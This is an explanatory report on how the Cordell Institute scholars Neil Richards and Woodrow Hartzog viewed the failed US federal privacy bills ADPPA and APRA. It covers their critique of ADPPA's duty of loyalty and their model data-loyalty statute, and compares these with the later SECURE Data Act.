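# Cordell Institute Positions on Two US Federal Privacy Bills, ADPPA and APRA

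## What were ADPPA and APRA, and what happened to them?

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 were bills in the US Congress that would have set privacy rules for most organizations in the country. The United States has federal laws for health records, credit reports, student records and some other kinds of data, but no general law on how companies may handle personal information. Democrats and Republicans worked together on both bills, but both died without a vote of the full House or Senate.

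A group of scholars at the Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law, a research center at Washington University in St. Louis, followed this legislation closely. Neil Richards directs the Institute. Woodrow Hartzog, who often writes with Richards, is a law professor at Boston University and, according to the Cordell Institute, a non-resident fellow who has testified several times before Congress. Ryan Durrie is the Institute's associate director for policy, and Jordan Francis was a research fellow there in 2022–23. The group filed some documents in the Institute's name, but Richards testified in a personal capacity. They commented on ADPPA at length. No published comment of theirs on APRA is known, so their view of that bill must be inferred from their general positions.

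### The terms of the debate

American companies mostly operate under notice and choice, in which a company discloses its data practices, usually in a privacy policy, and treats people who use the service as having accepted them. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, Kerry (2026) notes that this system and its pop-up consent forms have drawn widespread criticism since 2018, including from influential legislators.

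The main alternative to notice and choice is data minimization, a rule that a company may collect, use and share only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose. The rule restrains companies more when the statute lists the permitted purposes, because a company then cannot widen them by rewriting its privacy policy. If companies pick the purposes themselves, the rule comes close to notice and choice.

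Negotiators have found it hardest to agree on preemption and a private right of action. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal "floor" lets states add stronger protections, which a federal "ceiling" prevents. A private right of action lets individuals sue over a violation, instead of leaving enforcement to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency.

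### What the two bills contained

APRA borrowed heavily from ADPPA, and the two bills contained broadly similar rights and obligations. The fullest neutral account is the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), a legal summary for members of Congress that describes the April 2024 draft of APRA and compares it with ADPPA.

APRA would have applied to "covered entities", meaning most individuals, businesses and nonprofits that decide why and how to process personal data. Personal data included anything that identifies a person or could reasonably be linked to one. The bill would have given extra protection to sensitive data, including health, financial and genetic information, precise location and anything about a person under 17. The FTC could have added other types of data to that list.

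Data minimization was the core of both bills. APRA allowed a covered entity to handle personal data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the person had requested, to send a communication the person would expect, or to serve one of fifteen listed purposes, such as market research or defending a legal claim. ADPPA also tied data use to the service provided, with a list of permitted uses. Its drafters placed such limits under the title "duty of loyalty", but Richards and Hartzog thought the text did not justify that label.

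Besides these limits, the draft would have given people the right to see, correct, delete and export their data. Companies would normally have had 30 days to respond to a request, and the largest would have had 15. People could also have opted out of targeted advertising and of transfers of their data to others, and a company would have needed their express consent before transferring sensitive data. The draft also barred companies from using personal data to discriminate on the basis of a protected class such as race, and from using "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people away from exercising their rights.

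Large data holders, a category that began at $250 million in annual revenue, would have had additional duties. They would have had to evaluate the risks of their automated systems in written algorithmic impact assessments, and their chief executives would have had to certify compliance to the FTC every year. Data brokers, companies that make most of their money from data they did not collect from the people it describes, would have had to join a public register where anyone could tell every broker to stop collecting their data.

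APRA relied on the FTC, state officials and private suits for enforcement. Individuals could sue only over certain violations, and they usually had to notify the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem. Notice was not required for a "substantial privacy harm". In those cases, and in cases about minors, a company could not enforce an earlier arbitration agreement. Successful plaintiffs could recover their actual damages and obtain a court order against the practice.

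Both bills preempted state laws covering the same ground and then listed exceptions. APRA's included general consumer protection law, employee privacy and health privacy. The Congressional Research Service identified several points on which the two bills parted:

| | ADPPA | APRA (April 2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | Exempt from certain requirements | Exempt altogether |
| People under 17 | Ban on targeted advertising; a new youth privacy division at the FTC | Neither of these |
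| Algorithms | No equivalent opt-out | Right to opt out of certain algorithms |
| Private suits | Available two years after enactment | Available at once |
| Illinois biometric and genetic privacy acts; California's right to sue after a data breach | Expressly preserved | Not expressly preserved, though people could obtain the same remedies in certain cases |

The last row mattered a lot to the states concerned. Illinois's biometric law, for example, is one of the few American privacy statutes under which companies have paid large settlements.

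### ADPPA: a 53–2 vote and no floor

ADPPA began in "four corners" talks among the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate committees responsible for consumer privacy. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, represented the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Their Senate counterparts were Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. They were trying to end a stalemate that had lasted more than two years.

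Only three of the four, Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and Wicker, agreed on a discussion draft, which they released in June 2022. Cantwell opposed it, and because she chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, the bill had poor prospects in the Senate whatever the House did. The bill moved quickly in the House. It was introduced as H.R. 8152 and cleared a subcommittee, and the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022.

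ADPPA then stalled when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to bring it to the floor. California's leaders objected that it would preempt parts of their state's privacy law, and according to Kerry, Pelosi gave way to them. A coalition of 48 groups, including privacy, consumer, children's and civil rights organizations, had asked her for a vote. Kerry also recalls talking to influential California representatives who were ready to break with Pelosi if the bill came up. Nobody can test that recollection now, but the lopsided committee vote suggests that the lack of a floor vote held ADPPA back more than any lack of support among members.

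ADPPA is the only bill discussed here that advanced out of committee, but later accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, Quinlan (2026) writes in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that it failed to advance.

### APRA: a cancelled markup

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and McMorris Rodgers replaced Pallone as committee chair, while Pallone became the senior Democrat. Cantwell remained chair of the Senate committee, and Ted Cruz of Texas succeeded Wicker as its senior Republican. On April 7, 2024, with little warning, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers jointly released the draft of APRA. Cantwell, who had held out against ADPPA in 2022, was now a sponsor, but Pallone and Cruz, the other two committee leaders, did not join in presenting the bill.

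The House subcommittee responsible for data policy sent APRA to the full committee on May 23, 2024. The committee scheduled its own markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, for June 27. By then the bill was numbered H.R. 8818 and faced serious opposition from several sides. Some Republicans objected to its civil rights provision, which banned discriminatory uses of data. McMorris Rodgers removed the provision from the version prepared for the markup, and many of the advocacy groups that had backed the bill withdrew their support, as did Democrats. Cruz opposed letting individuals sue. According to reports that Kerry cites, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the markup. The committee cancelled it, and APRA never received a full committee vote.

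In 2019, Kerry sorted the disputes in privacy legislation by how complex they were and how far apart the parties stood. He classed preemption and private lawsuits as "endgame" issues, for which workable statutory language already existed and only a political choice remained. A Brookings report the next year proposed the obvious trade, in which Republicans and business would get substantial preemption and Democrats would get strong protections with some right to sue. Both ADPPA and APRA, as introduced, contained a version of that bargain. Kerry concludes that the two endgame issues defeated both bills. That explanation fits ADPPA, at least on preemption, but it fits APRA less well because, by Kerry's own account, the deletion of the civil rights provision lost the bill its Democratic support before anyone could vote on the rest.

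David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, gives more weight to the states, and says some past efforts failed because lawmakers from California and elsewhere would not accept losing their states' laws. That obstacle has grown since the House committee approved ADPPA, when one state had a comprehensive consumer privacy law in force. By the spring of 2026, 22 states had enacted one.

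### The SECURE Data Act

After the 2024 elections, Republicans controlled both chambers, and the new chair of Energy and Commerce, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, dropped the bipartisan approach. In February 2025 he set up an all-Republican working group under John Joyce of Pennsylvania. After about 15 months and more than 250 written responses to its request for comments, the group produced H.R. 8413, the Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act, or SECURE Data Act. The bill was introduced on April 21, 2026, with Joyce and eight other Republicans as sponsors (U.S. Congress, 2026).

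The working group set ADPPA and APRA aside and used state statutes as its model. All the state laws except California's share a template that began as an unsuccessful bill in Washington State. Kerry takes this point from an analysis by Jordan Francis, the former Cordell fellow, who had moved to the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization. People would get rights to see, correct, delete and move their data, and to opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling that leads to legally significant decisions. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data.

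The new bill departs furthest from ADPPA and APRA in its data minimization rule. Companies would have to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). ADPPA and APRA judged necessity by the service a person had requested and a statutory list. The new bill would judge it by the company's own disclosure, so a sufficiently broad privacy policy would satisfy the rule.

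The bill also has no private right of action, so enforcement would fall to the FTC and state attorneys general. It replaces the earlier civil rights provision with a ban on discrimination that federal civil rights law already forbids, and it bars the FTC from enforcing that ban. It preempts any state law that "relates to" its provisions. In *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026) expect that wording to displace state privacy laws and data broker registries, and possibly some laws for particular sectors. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the SECURE Data Act*, that the bill could also wipe out state civil rights laws as they apply to data, because one line of it touches on civil rights. A court might read the clause more narrowly,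 but the wording leaves room for Null's argument.

At a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, the chair, Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis, argued for a national standard because Americans' protection now depends on the state they live in, and more than half the states have no comprehensive law. Business witnesses agreed. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce reported support from more than 120 state and local chambers and pointed out that no state using this template had allowed private suits, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2026). Pallone answered that the bill was still notice and consent, and cited ADPPA and APRA as the kind of compromise Congress should return to. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, likewise called the bill's minimization rule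 a step back from the bipartisan bills.

Some of the doubts came from Republicans. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get a clear opt-in before sharing anyone's data. Roll Call reported that Cliff Bentz of Oregon wondered what consent means online and admitted to scrolling past policies and clicking "yes".

LegiScan's tracking record, *SECURE Data Act* (2026), showed that the bill had 11 Republican sponsors by the end of August and no formal action since its referral to committee in April. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, IAPP's managing director in Washington, told Quinlan that the chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing that year was "vanishingly small". No markup or vote had come to light by early December 2026.

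On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, judges that the result closes the Republican route to preemption for at least two years, though Democrats cannot legislate alone either because of President Trump's veto and the Senate's 60-vote threshold. H.R. 8413 will lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce again. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, lists federal privacy legislation among the subjects the committee could take up.

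## What did Richards and Hartzog think was missing from ADPPA's duty of loyalty?

In *We're So Close to Getting Data Loyalty Right*, an IAPP article from June 14, 2022, Hartzog and Richards argued that ADPPA's discussion draft lacked a general duty of data loyalty, although it had a title called "Duty of Loyalty". By a duty of data loyalty they mean a duty not to process people's data or design technology in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The House committee had not yet voted on the bill when the article came out.

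Richards and Hartzog still praised the bill, calling it "the most significant bipartisan privacy legislation introduced in more than a decade" and a sincere attempt to move beyond notice and choice. The Cordell Institute repeated this praise when it announced the article. They thought the loyalty duties were possibly the most significant part of the bill because such duties could make manipulation less profitable and long-term relationships with customers more profitable. They also saw lawmakers converging on the idea in several Senate bills and in proposals in New York, Massachusetts and California.

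Richards and Hartzog argued that privacy rules last for decades, much as roads stay where people first lay them, so Congress needed to get loyalty right at the start. They thought the pending federal bills weakened loyalty, either by covering only one aspect of it, as ADPPA did, or by covering more of it but requiring proof of harm.

### Data minimization under a loyalty title

The draft's loyalty title opened with section 101, a data minimization rule. It barred companies from collecting, processing or transferring personal data beyond what was "reasonably necessary, proportionate, and limited to" providing a service the person had requested, sending a communication the person would reasonably anticipate, or serving a purpose the bill expressly permitted.

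Richards and Hartzog had long argued for strong minimization rules, which they regard as a key part of loyalty. Richards, Hartzog and Francis later explained in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023) that a company can show loyalty by collecting only the data it needs to serve its customers, instead of whatever might benefit the company now or later. If the data is necessary for something the customer asked for, there is little reason to suspect the company of enriching itself at the customer's expense.

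But a company can also betray people with data it has a legitimate reason to hold. The IAPP article lists manipulation, breaches of confidentiality, wrongful discrimination, and "reckless and extractive engagement models", meaning services designed to extract as much attention and data as possible. Minimization rules address many of these problems only indirectly, by reducing the data a company has.

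A video app might, for example, record what a person watches in order to recommend more videos. Keeping that record probably passes a minimization test, because the person asked for recommendations. But the app could also use the record to work out when the person finds it hardest to stop watching, and send prompts at those times. To challenge this second use under section 101, a regulator would have to argue that it was unnecessary to the service, whereas a loyalty rule would let the regulator argue directly that it worked against the person's interests.

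The gap was wider for some of the four problems than for others. Section 101 covered transfers as well as collection, so it would have stopped some breaches of confidence fairly directly. It would have done much less to prevent manipulative design, which may need very little data about any one person.

### Loyalty without a harm requirement

Richards and Hartzog's second objection was that two Senate bills, which defined loyalty more broadly than ADPPA did, required some harm beyond the disloyalty itself. The bills were the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (COPRA), Maria Cantwell's rival to ADPPA, and the Data Care Act, sponsored by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. According to Richards and colleagues, Schatz had also written to ADPPA's negotiators on June 1, 2022 to urge a duty of loyalty.

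Richards and Hartzog think this confuses loyalty with care. A duty of care forbids harming others unreasonably or exposing them to unreasonable risk, so it makes sense for a claim to require harm. A duty of loyalty protects the relationship of trust, and a trusted party can breach the duty without causing harm or even making it likely. Their example is a lawyer who uses a client's business secrets to make money, which is a legal wrong even if the client loses nothing. That is settled law for lawyers, but whether to hold technology companies to the same standard is a policy choice.

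It does show what the Senate bills would have missed. In the text of COPRA that reached the U.S. Congress as S. 3195, the section headed "Duty of loyalty" banned deceptive data practices and harmful ones. A practice was harmful if it caused, or was likely to cause, any of the following:

- financial, physical or reputational injury
- an intrusion on a person's solitude or private affairs that a reasonable person would find offensive
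- other substantial injury

A company that behaved like the lawyer, profiting from customers' secrets without deceiving or injuring them, probably would not have broken either ban. It would have been liable only if it violated another part of the bill, such as the separate minimization rule, which was weaker than ADPPA's because it let a company process data for the purposes described in its own privacy policy. Richards and Hartzog were discussing a later draft of COPRA, which included minimization in its loyalty duties but defined harmful practices in much the same way.

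The U.S. Senate's *Data Care Act of 2021* set two conditions for a breach of loyalty. The provider had to use data in a way that benefited itself to the user's detriment. The use also had to cause reasonably foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or else be "unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable user. A company in the lawyer's position would not meet the first condition unless a court counted the betrayal itself as a detriment. The second condition is looser than the phrase "harm requirement" suggests, since a company could meet it without causing physical or financial harm. Richards and Hartzog said only that the bill's harm requirements were "somewhat similar" to COPRA's, which is fair but leaves out the "highly offensive" alternative.

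S. 3570, a Senate bill in the 2025–26 Congress, has the same three duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality and again ties loyalty to harm, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

Even if a statute dropped its harm requirement, a plaintiff would still need a concrete injury to have standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Richards and colleagues note that recent Supreme Court decisions have made standing harder for privacy plaintiffs to establish. Someone whose data a company exploited without measurable damage might therefore have a sound claim under the statute but be unable to sue in federal court. FTC enforcement would not depend on that person's standing.

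Richards and Hartzog thought the Kids Online Safety Act came closest of any bill to a proper duty of loyalty but gave that duty the wrong name. The 2022 text, sponsored by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, required platforms to act in the best interests of minors who used them, which Richards and Hartzog consider the defining element of loyalty. The section was headed "Duty of care", which suited only part of it, including a subsection on preventing harm to minors. Richards and Hartzog wanted statutes to impose duties of both loyalty and care and keep them distinct, even though a single action will often violate both.

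### What the committee's text changed

The Energy and Commerce Committee approved a revised ADPPA five weeks after the article appeared. The version printed in the committee's House report kept the title "Duty of Loyalty" and the minimization rule beneath it. The rule limited companies to "what is reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a requested product or service, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes, including billing, security, product recalls, public-interest research and advertising. Section 101 also banned deceptive marketing, a ban that the IAPP article had not mentioned in describing the draft.

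Section 102, "Loyalty duties", was stricter. A company could collect or process sensitive data only if that was "strictly necessary" for a requested service or for most of the listed purposes, and it generally needed express consent to pass such data to a third party. Richards and Hartzog had already welcomed the draft's "loyalty duties" as the kind of specific rules that should support a general one, a design they call the loyalty two-step.

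The 17 purposes included targeted advertising, subject to an opt-out. But the definition of sensitive data included a person's online activities over time and across other companies' websites, and section 102 did not allow companies to process sensitive data for advertising. Together, the two sections would have kept much cross-site tracking out of targeted ads. Richards and Hartzog had called for limits on some advertising of this kind, so the committee's text met at least part of their request.

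The rest of Title I did not contain a best-interests rule either. Section 103 required reasonable policies to reduce privacy risks, including in the design of products. It singled out "substantial" risks, which the bill defined in terms of foreseeable physical or economic injury, highly offensive intrusions and discrimination. By the scholars' own distinction, section 103 looks more like a duty of care. Section 104, on "loyalty to individuals with respect to pricing", stopped companies from retaliating against people who used their rights under the bill, for example by charging them more.

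Some of the protections missing from ADPPA's loyalty title appeared elsewhere in the bill. Section 207 of the reported bill banned uses of data that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, so the criticism about discrimination applies more to the loyalty title than to the bill as a whole. The bill's protections against manipulation were much narrower. Sections 203 and 204 prohibited interfaces that impaired people's choices, but only when people were trying to exercise rights such as deletion or opting out. Those sections would not have covered a design that manipulated someone into spending more time or money on a service.

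The changes did not alter the scholars' main conclusion. After the bill failed, Richards and colleagues said ADPPA had a "limited duty of loyalty", with no broad rule against conflicts of interest. They still called its minimization rule robust and "loyalty-based".

### APRA: a minimization rule without the loyalty label

APRA dropped the loyalty title and kept the minimization rule. In *Privacy Bill Faceoff*, a comparison of ADPPA with the April 2024 draft of APRA, the technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) found a "narrow" duty of loyalty in ADPPA and none in APRA. The version introduced that June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), has no title or section named for loyalty either. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the drafts mentions "bona fide loyalty programs", but these are programs that give shoppers rewards.

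The minimization rules themselves differed in several ways:

| | ADPPA, committee text (2022) | APRA, as introduced (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Title containing the rule | "Duty of Loyalty" | "American Privacy Rights" |
| General test | "reasonably necessary and proportionate" | "necessary, proportionate, and limited" |
| Conduct covered | Collecting, processing and transferring data | The same, plus retaining data and directing a service provider to do any of these |
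| Messages a person would expect, other than ads | One of the listed purposes | Part of the basic rule |
| Listed purposes | 17 | 17, and the company must be able to demonstrate that it keeps to them |
| Improving a product | Allowed with data collected for that product | Allowed by a route that turns the data into de-identified data |
| Market research | Not listed | Listed |
| Sensitive data | "Strictly necessary" test for collection and processing; consent for most transfers | Consent for most transfers; consent to collect biometric or genetic data |
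| Targeted advertising | Allowed with non-sensitive data, subject to an opt-out; banned for people under 17 | The same |

On its face, APRA's general test was stricter. The Congressional Research Service paraphrased it as "reasonably necessary and proportionate", but the introduced bill left out "reasonably". It is hard to tell how much that would have mattered, because both bills left the FTC to issue guidance on the test and a court might have read some reasonableness into "proportionate". Covering retention was a clearer improvement, since a company could have broken the rule just by keeping data too long. But APRA had no separate "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data, and it added market research to the permitted purposes.

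Richards and Hartzog have no known published comment on APRA, so their views here are inferred from what they wrote about the earlier bills. They would probably have liked APRA's minimization rule, which did not require proof of harm. They would probably also have repeated their main objection, that a stricter limit on data is still not a general duty to respect people's best interests. The introduced bill also dropped the civil rights provision, which left it weaker than ADPPA on discrimination, one of the problems they wanted loyalty rules to cover.

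Harm did matter to enforcement under APRA. Some of the bill's advantages for people who sued depended on a "substantial privacy harm", meaning a financial loss of at least $10,000 or certain kinds of physical or mental harm. This limited remedies without changing the duty itself, since a company could break the minimization rule without causing any such harm. The scholars' objection to COPRA and the Data Care Act concerned the definition of disloyalty, so it would not apply directly here.

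It is harder to guess how Richards and Hartzog would have viewed APRA's omission of the label "duty of loyalty." They had criticized ADPPA for giving that label to a minimization rule, which APRA no longer did. But Richards and colleagues also gave ADPPA's "use of loyalty language" as one reason for basing their own statute on the bill, and APRA had no such language.

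## What would they have written instead?

In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, Richards and colleagues drafted a privacy statute with the general duty of loyalty that ADPPA lacked. They wrote it for state legislatures and planned a federal version. They copied some of ADPPA's provisions word for word.

Richards and colleagues based their draft on ADPPA, though they did not consider it an ideal privacy law. Scholars and policymakers had asked whether data loyalty could work as legislation, and adapting a bill with bipartisan support was a better way to answer them than writing one from scratch. Interest groups had already negotiated over ADPPA's language, and the bill had made it through a committee markup. They also relied heavily on a version of ADPPA that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had adapted for the states.

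Because of this approach, the model statute has some of the same gaps as ADPPA. For example, it does not cover employees' data. According to a footnote, the exclusion came with ADPPA's text and does not mean the drafters thought employees' data should go unprotected.

### The general duty

The model statute follows the "loyalty two-step" that Hartzog and Richards set out in an earlier essay, *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022). A broad primary duty covers disloyal conduct that nobody foresaw, and stricter subsidiary duties cover the situations where betrayal is most likely. Wherever the subsidiary duties apply, they take precedence over the primary duty.

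Covered entities owe the primary duty to "trusting parties", the people who entrust them with their data and online experiences. The duty only forbids conflicts with those people's best interests, so a company may otherwise pursue its own interests and does not have to promote its users' interests.

Richards and Hartzog developed the theory in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), where they explain why they based the duty on people's best interests rather than obedience to their wishes. A lawyer must ultimately follow a client's wishes, even mistaken ones, but a trustee for a teenage orphan can refuse to spend the trust's money on sports cars. Richards and Hartzog think internet users need the second kind of loyalty because companies have much more knowledge and power than their users.

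A practice conflicts with people's best interests if it produces "a disproportionate allocation of benefits in favor of the covered entity", compared with the risk to individuals and the public. A typical case is a company that gives people a coupon or a minor feature in exchange for data its whole business depends on.

The essay states this test three times, but only one version has "significantly" before "disproportionate". The word would matter in close cases, because without it a plaintiff could win by showing that the company's gain was somewhat out of proportion to the risk. The appendix, which contains the proposed law, omits the word. But the essay calls the primary duty "relatively weak" and treats a company gaining significantly more than its users as a sign of exploitation, which fits the version with "significantly" better.

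A footnote to the statute makes the test even less clear. It compares the risks to users with the benefits to both users and the company, so a larger profit for the company would help justify a risk, whereas in the statutory text a larger profit counts against the company. A court would probably follow the text, but a legislature should resolve the conflict before adopting the statute.

The statute covers many kinds of risk, following a classification of privacy harms by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. These include physical and financial harm, emotional distress, discrimination, damaged relationships and manipulation. Richards and colleagues added "loss", which covers captured attention and what else a person could have done with the time. Because the test is for risk, a plaintiff would not have to prove that any of these harms had happened.

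The extent of the duty depends on exposure, meaning how vulnerable a person has become to the company. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* (2022) points out that people do not give a car dealer pictures of their children or the names of their closest friends, but they share both with Facebook. A company would assess exposure by considering how long the relationship has lasted, how sensitive the data is, and which choices it controls. Google would have no duty to remind Android users to brush their teeth, but a dental health app might, depending on what it had promised. Neither could sell people's data to insurers who might use it against them.

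Companies cannot know what is best for every user, so the statute's standard for their conduct is the interests of a "reasonable trusting party", an ordinary person whose choices involve "only a reasonable allocation of risks and benefits". The definition is somewhat circular, since a reasonable allocation is what a court would be trying to identify.

When different groups of users have conflicting interests, a company should put the most vulnerable group first, considering characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and should otherwise avoid favoring anyone. Richards and colleagues put this rule in the proposed legislative findings, which would guide courts but would not bind companies directly.

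### The five subsidiary duties

| Duty | Main rules | Sources of the language |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Handle only data that is strictly necessary for a requested service or a legitimate interest | ADPPA; European data protection law |
| Personalization | No targeted ads that conflict with people's best interests; no ads based on activity across different companies' services | ADPPA; California's privacy law |
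| Gatekeeping | Bind recipients of data by contract; keep data secure; guard against scraping, the automated copying of data by outsiders | Hartzog's earlier work on confidentiality, for the contracts |
| Influencing | No unfair, deceptive or abusive design | Federal consumer protection and financial law |
| Mediation | Take reasonable steps against bullying, harassment and addiction-like use; give people protective settings by default | Youth privacy bills, including the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act; credit reporting law |

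A state attorney general could add subsidiary duties by regulation. The mediation duty would give everyone protections that other bills proposed for minors, because Richards and colleagues think strong general rules would protect children too. People could, for example, switch off autoplay, limit their time on a service and opt out of recommendations based on their data.

The collection duty replaces "reasonably necessary" in ADPPA's minimization rule with "strictly necessary". It also replaces the rule's list of 17 permitted purposes with an exception for a company's "legitimate interests". Richards and colleagues worried that a fixed list would soon be out of date. They left regulators and courts to decide which interests qualify.

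They expected the words "strictly necessary" to prevent abuse of the exception, but the statute's definition of a legitimate interest weakens those words. European law requires a company to show that it needs the data for its purpose, and then requires that purpose to be weighed against the person's rights. The model statute merges the two steps by treating collection or processing as strictly necessary whenever the person's interests and rights do not override the company's interest.

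A retailer might, for example, want to keep years of browsing records to improve its website. Under ADPPA, it would have had to show that it reasonably needed all those records. The model statute would let it argue instead that no customer's interests outweighed its own, and so avoid explaining why a smaller sample would not be enough. Here the model statute might require less of a company than ADPPA.

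Other parts of the statute limit the damage. Data use must still be proportionate, and an interest that conflicts with people's best interests is not legitimate. The loose definition also does not mention transfers, so a company would probably have to meet the ordinary meaning of "strictly necessary" before transferring data. Still, deleting one sentence of the definition would bring the rule closer to what its drafters wanted.

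The personalization duty allows targeted advertising unless it conflicts with people's best interests. It bans "cross-context behavioral advertising", which uses a person's activity on other companies' websites and apps. This includes retargeting, in which ads for a product follow a shopper from site to site. ADPPA would have limited such ads only indirectly, through its rules on sensitive data. Ads based only on a page's content would remain legal.

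### Consent, lawsuits and data brokers

Consent cannot excuse a disloyal practice under the model statute. Richards and colleagues distinguish consent, which alters the legal relationship, from choice, which includes picking a service or changing its settings. Companies use consent to attach unrelated data practices to a service that people want. The essay compares the limit on consent with food safety law, under which shoppers choose what to eat but cannot consent to unsafe food. ADPPA, by contrast, let companies transfer sensitive data to third parties with a person's express consent. The disadvantage of the stricter approach is that an adult who would gladly trade data for a discount could not agree to a disloyal deal.

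People could sue starting two years after the law took effect, and a company could not use its terms of service to force them into arbitration or make them waive their rights. Courts could compensate people for their losses, award restitution, and order a company to give up its profits. Richards and colleagues included the last two remedies because a law that only compensated losses would bring back the harm requirement they had tried to remove. A state law might also avoid some of the problems with standing, since the federal rule does not bind state courts.

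Richards and colleagues admit that the statute would not fully deal with data brokers and advertising networks. These businesses have no direct relationship with the people whose data they use, so they would not owe those people the primary duty. Brokers would have to register, and companies that sent them data would have to bind them by contract to follow the statute. The people described in the data could enforce those contracts. These requirements would reduce the supply of data to brokers, but Richards and colleagues accept that other rules would be necessary.

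### One example under both texts

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* quotes the scholar Shoshana Zuboff on advertisers' old ambition to reach a particular person when a message is most likely to influence them. A company with a good reason to hold someone's data can now often do this.

Suppose a mobile game records when people play and whether they win, because it needs that data to work. The records show that one adult player spends most freely after midnight, following a string of losses. The game's maker starts sending that player offers for extra lives at those times.

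ADPPA would have allowed the maker to collect the data, because the player had asked for the game. It would probably have allowed the offers too, because the permitted purposes in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) included marketing a company's own products to anyone aged 17 or over. A regulator could argue that the maker did not need to exploit losing streaks to advertise. The maker would answer that well-timed offers sell better, and section 101 did not require them to be good for the player. If the offers counted as targeted advertising, the player could opt out.

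The result would be different if the maker used its records to infer that the player was depressed. ADPPA classed information that reveals a person's mental health as sensitive, so section 102 would have barred the maker from using it for marketing, even to market its own products.

Under the model statute, the original offers seem to breach the primary duty, because the maker gets the extra revenue while the player risks overspending and manipulation. The offers also look like abusive design under section 7, which bans designs that exploit predictable biases to interfere with people's decisions "in an adversarial way". The separate ban on unfair design might not apply, because it requires substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid, and a few dollars spent at midnight may not meet that test.

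However, the maker would have a defense. Section 5(d) provides that "First party advertising or marketing does not violate the duty of loyalty." The offers fit the statute's definition of such marketing because the maker sends them within its own app and uses data it collected itself. Read literally, section 5(d) defeats the claim under the primary duty.

It is less clear whether section 5(d) would also defeat the claim of abusive design. Section 3, which contains the primary duty, is headed "Duty of Loyalty," so a court could decide that section 7 still applied. But the essay also calls the rules in section 7 a duty of loyalty. The narrower reading of section 5(d), under which section 7 still applies, makes more sense because the broader one would also excuse deceptive designs in a company's own marketing.

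The model statute would therefore probably stop the offers, but it would have to rely on the abusive design rule, because section 5(d) interferes with the best-interests rule. The depressed player might even be safer under ADPPA, because the model statute has no separate ban on using sensitive data for marketing and treats sensitivity mainly as a factor in assessing exposure.

### Objections and replies

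Hartzog and Richards (2022) write in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* that the most common objection to a duty of loyalty is that it is vague. Some critics also expect companies to reduce it to paperwork. Hartzog and Richards reply that a general duty has to be flexible to deal with new technology, and that specific rules can make it clear enough to follow. The model statute also limits the duty to a person's exposure and uses a reasonable-person standard.

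These replies work better for the specific rules than for the general one. A company can tell whether its ads use data from other websites, but it would have much more trouble telling when its benefits had become disproportionate, because the statute provides no common scale for comparing profit and risk. Courts apply other open-ended standards, such as negligence, but companies would face considerable uncertainty until courts had decided enough cases.

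*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* concedes that full fiduciary duties, the demanding obligations that trustees and lawyers owe, could make it quite costly for businesses to collect and use data. The model statute imposes a weaker primary duty and exempts small businesses. To qualify for the exemption, a business must average no more than $41 million in annual revenue, must not be a data broker, and must not handle data on more than 200,000 people a year, not counting data it needs for payments and soon deletes.

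Other critics doubt that a duty of loyalty suits large platforms at all. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (Serwin, Richards and colleagues, 2026) names the legal scholars Julie Cohen and James Grimmelmann among the critics of the idea, and lists the objection that duties based on relationships will not scale to the platform economy. A doctor can consider each patient's interests, but a platform may have hundreds of millions of users. The real problem may also be the platform's business model.

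Hartzog and Richards agree that loyalty does not suit every problem. They argue that unequal relationships between people and platforms are a large part of the problem, and that lawmakers and judges wrongly treat these relationships as ordinary bargains between equals. They also want companies to consider the interests of users as a group, which makes the number of users less of an obstacle to loyalty. Their reply is reasonable for companies that deal directly with the public, but the gap for data brokers suggests the critics are right about some of the rest of the industry.

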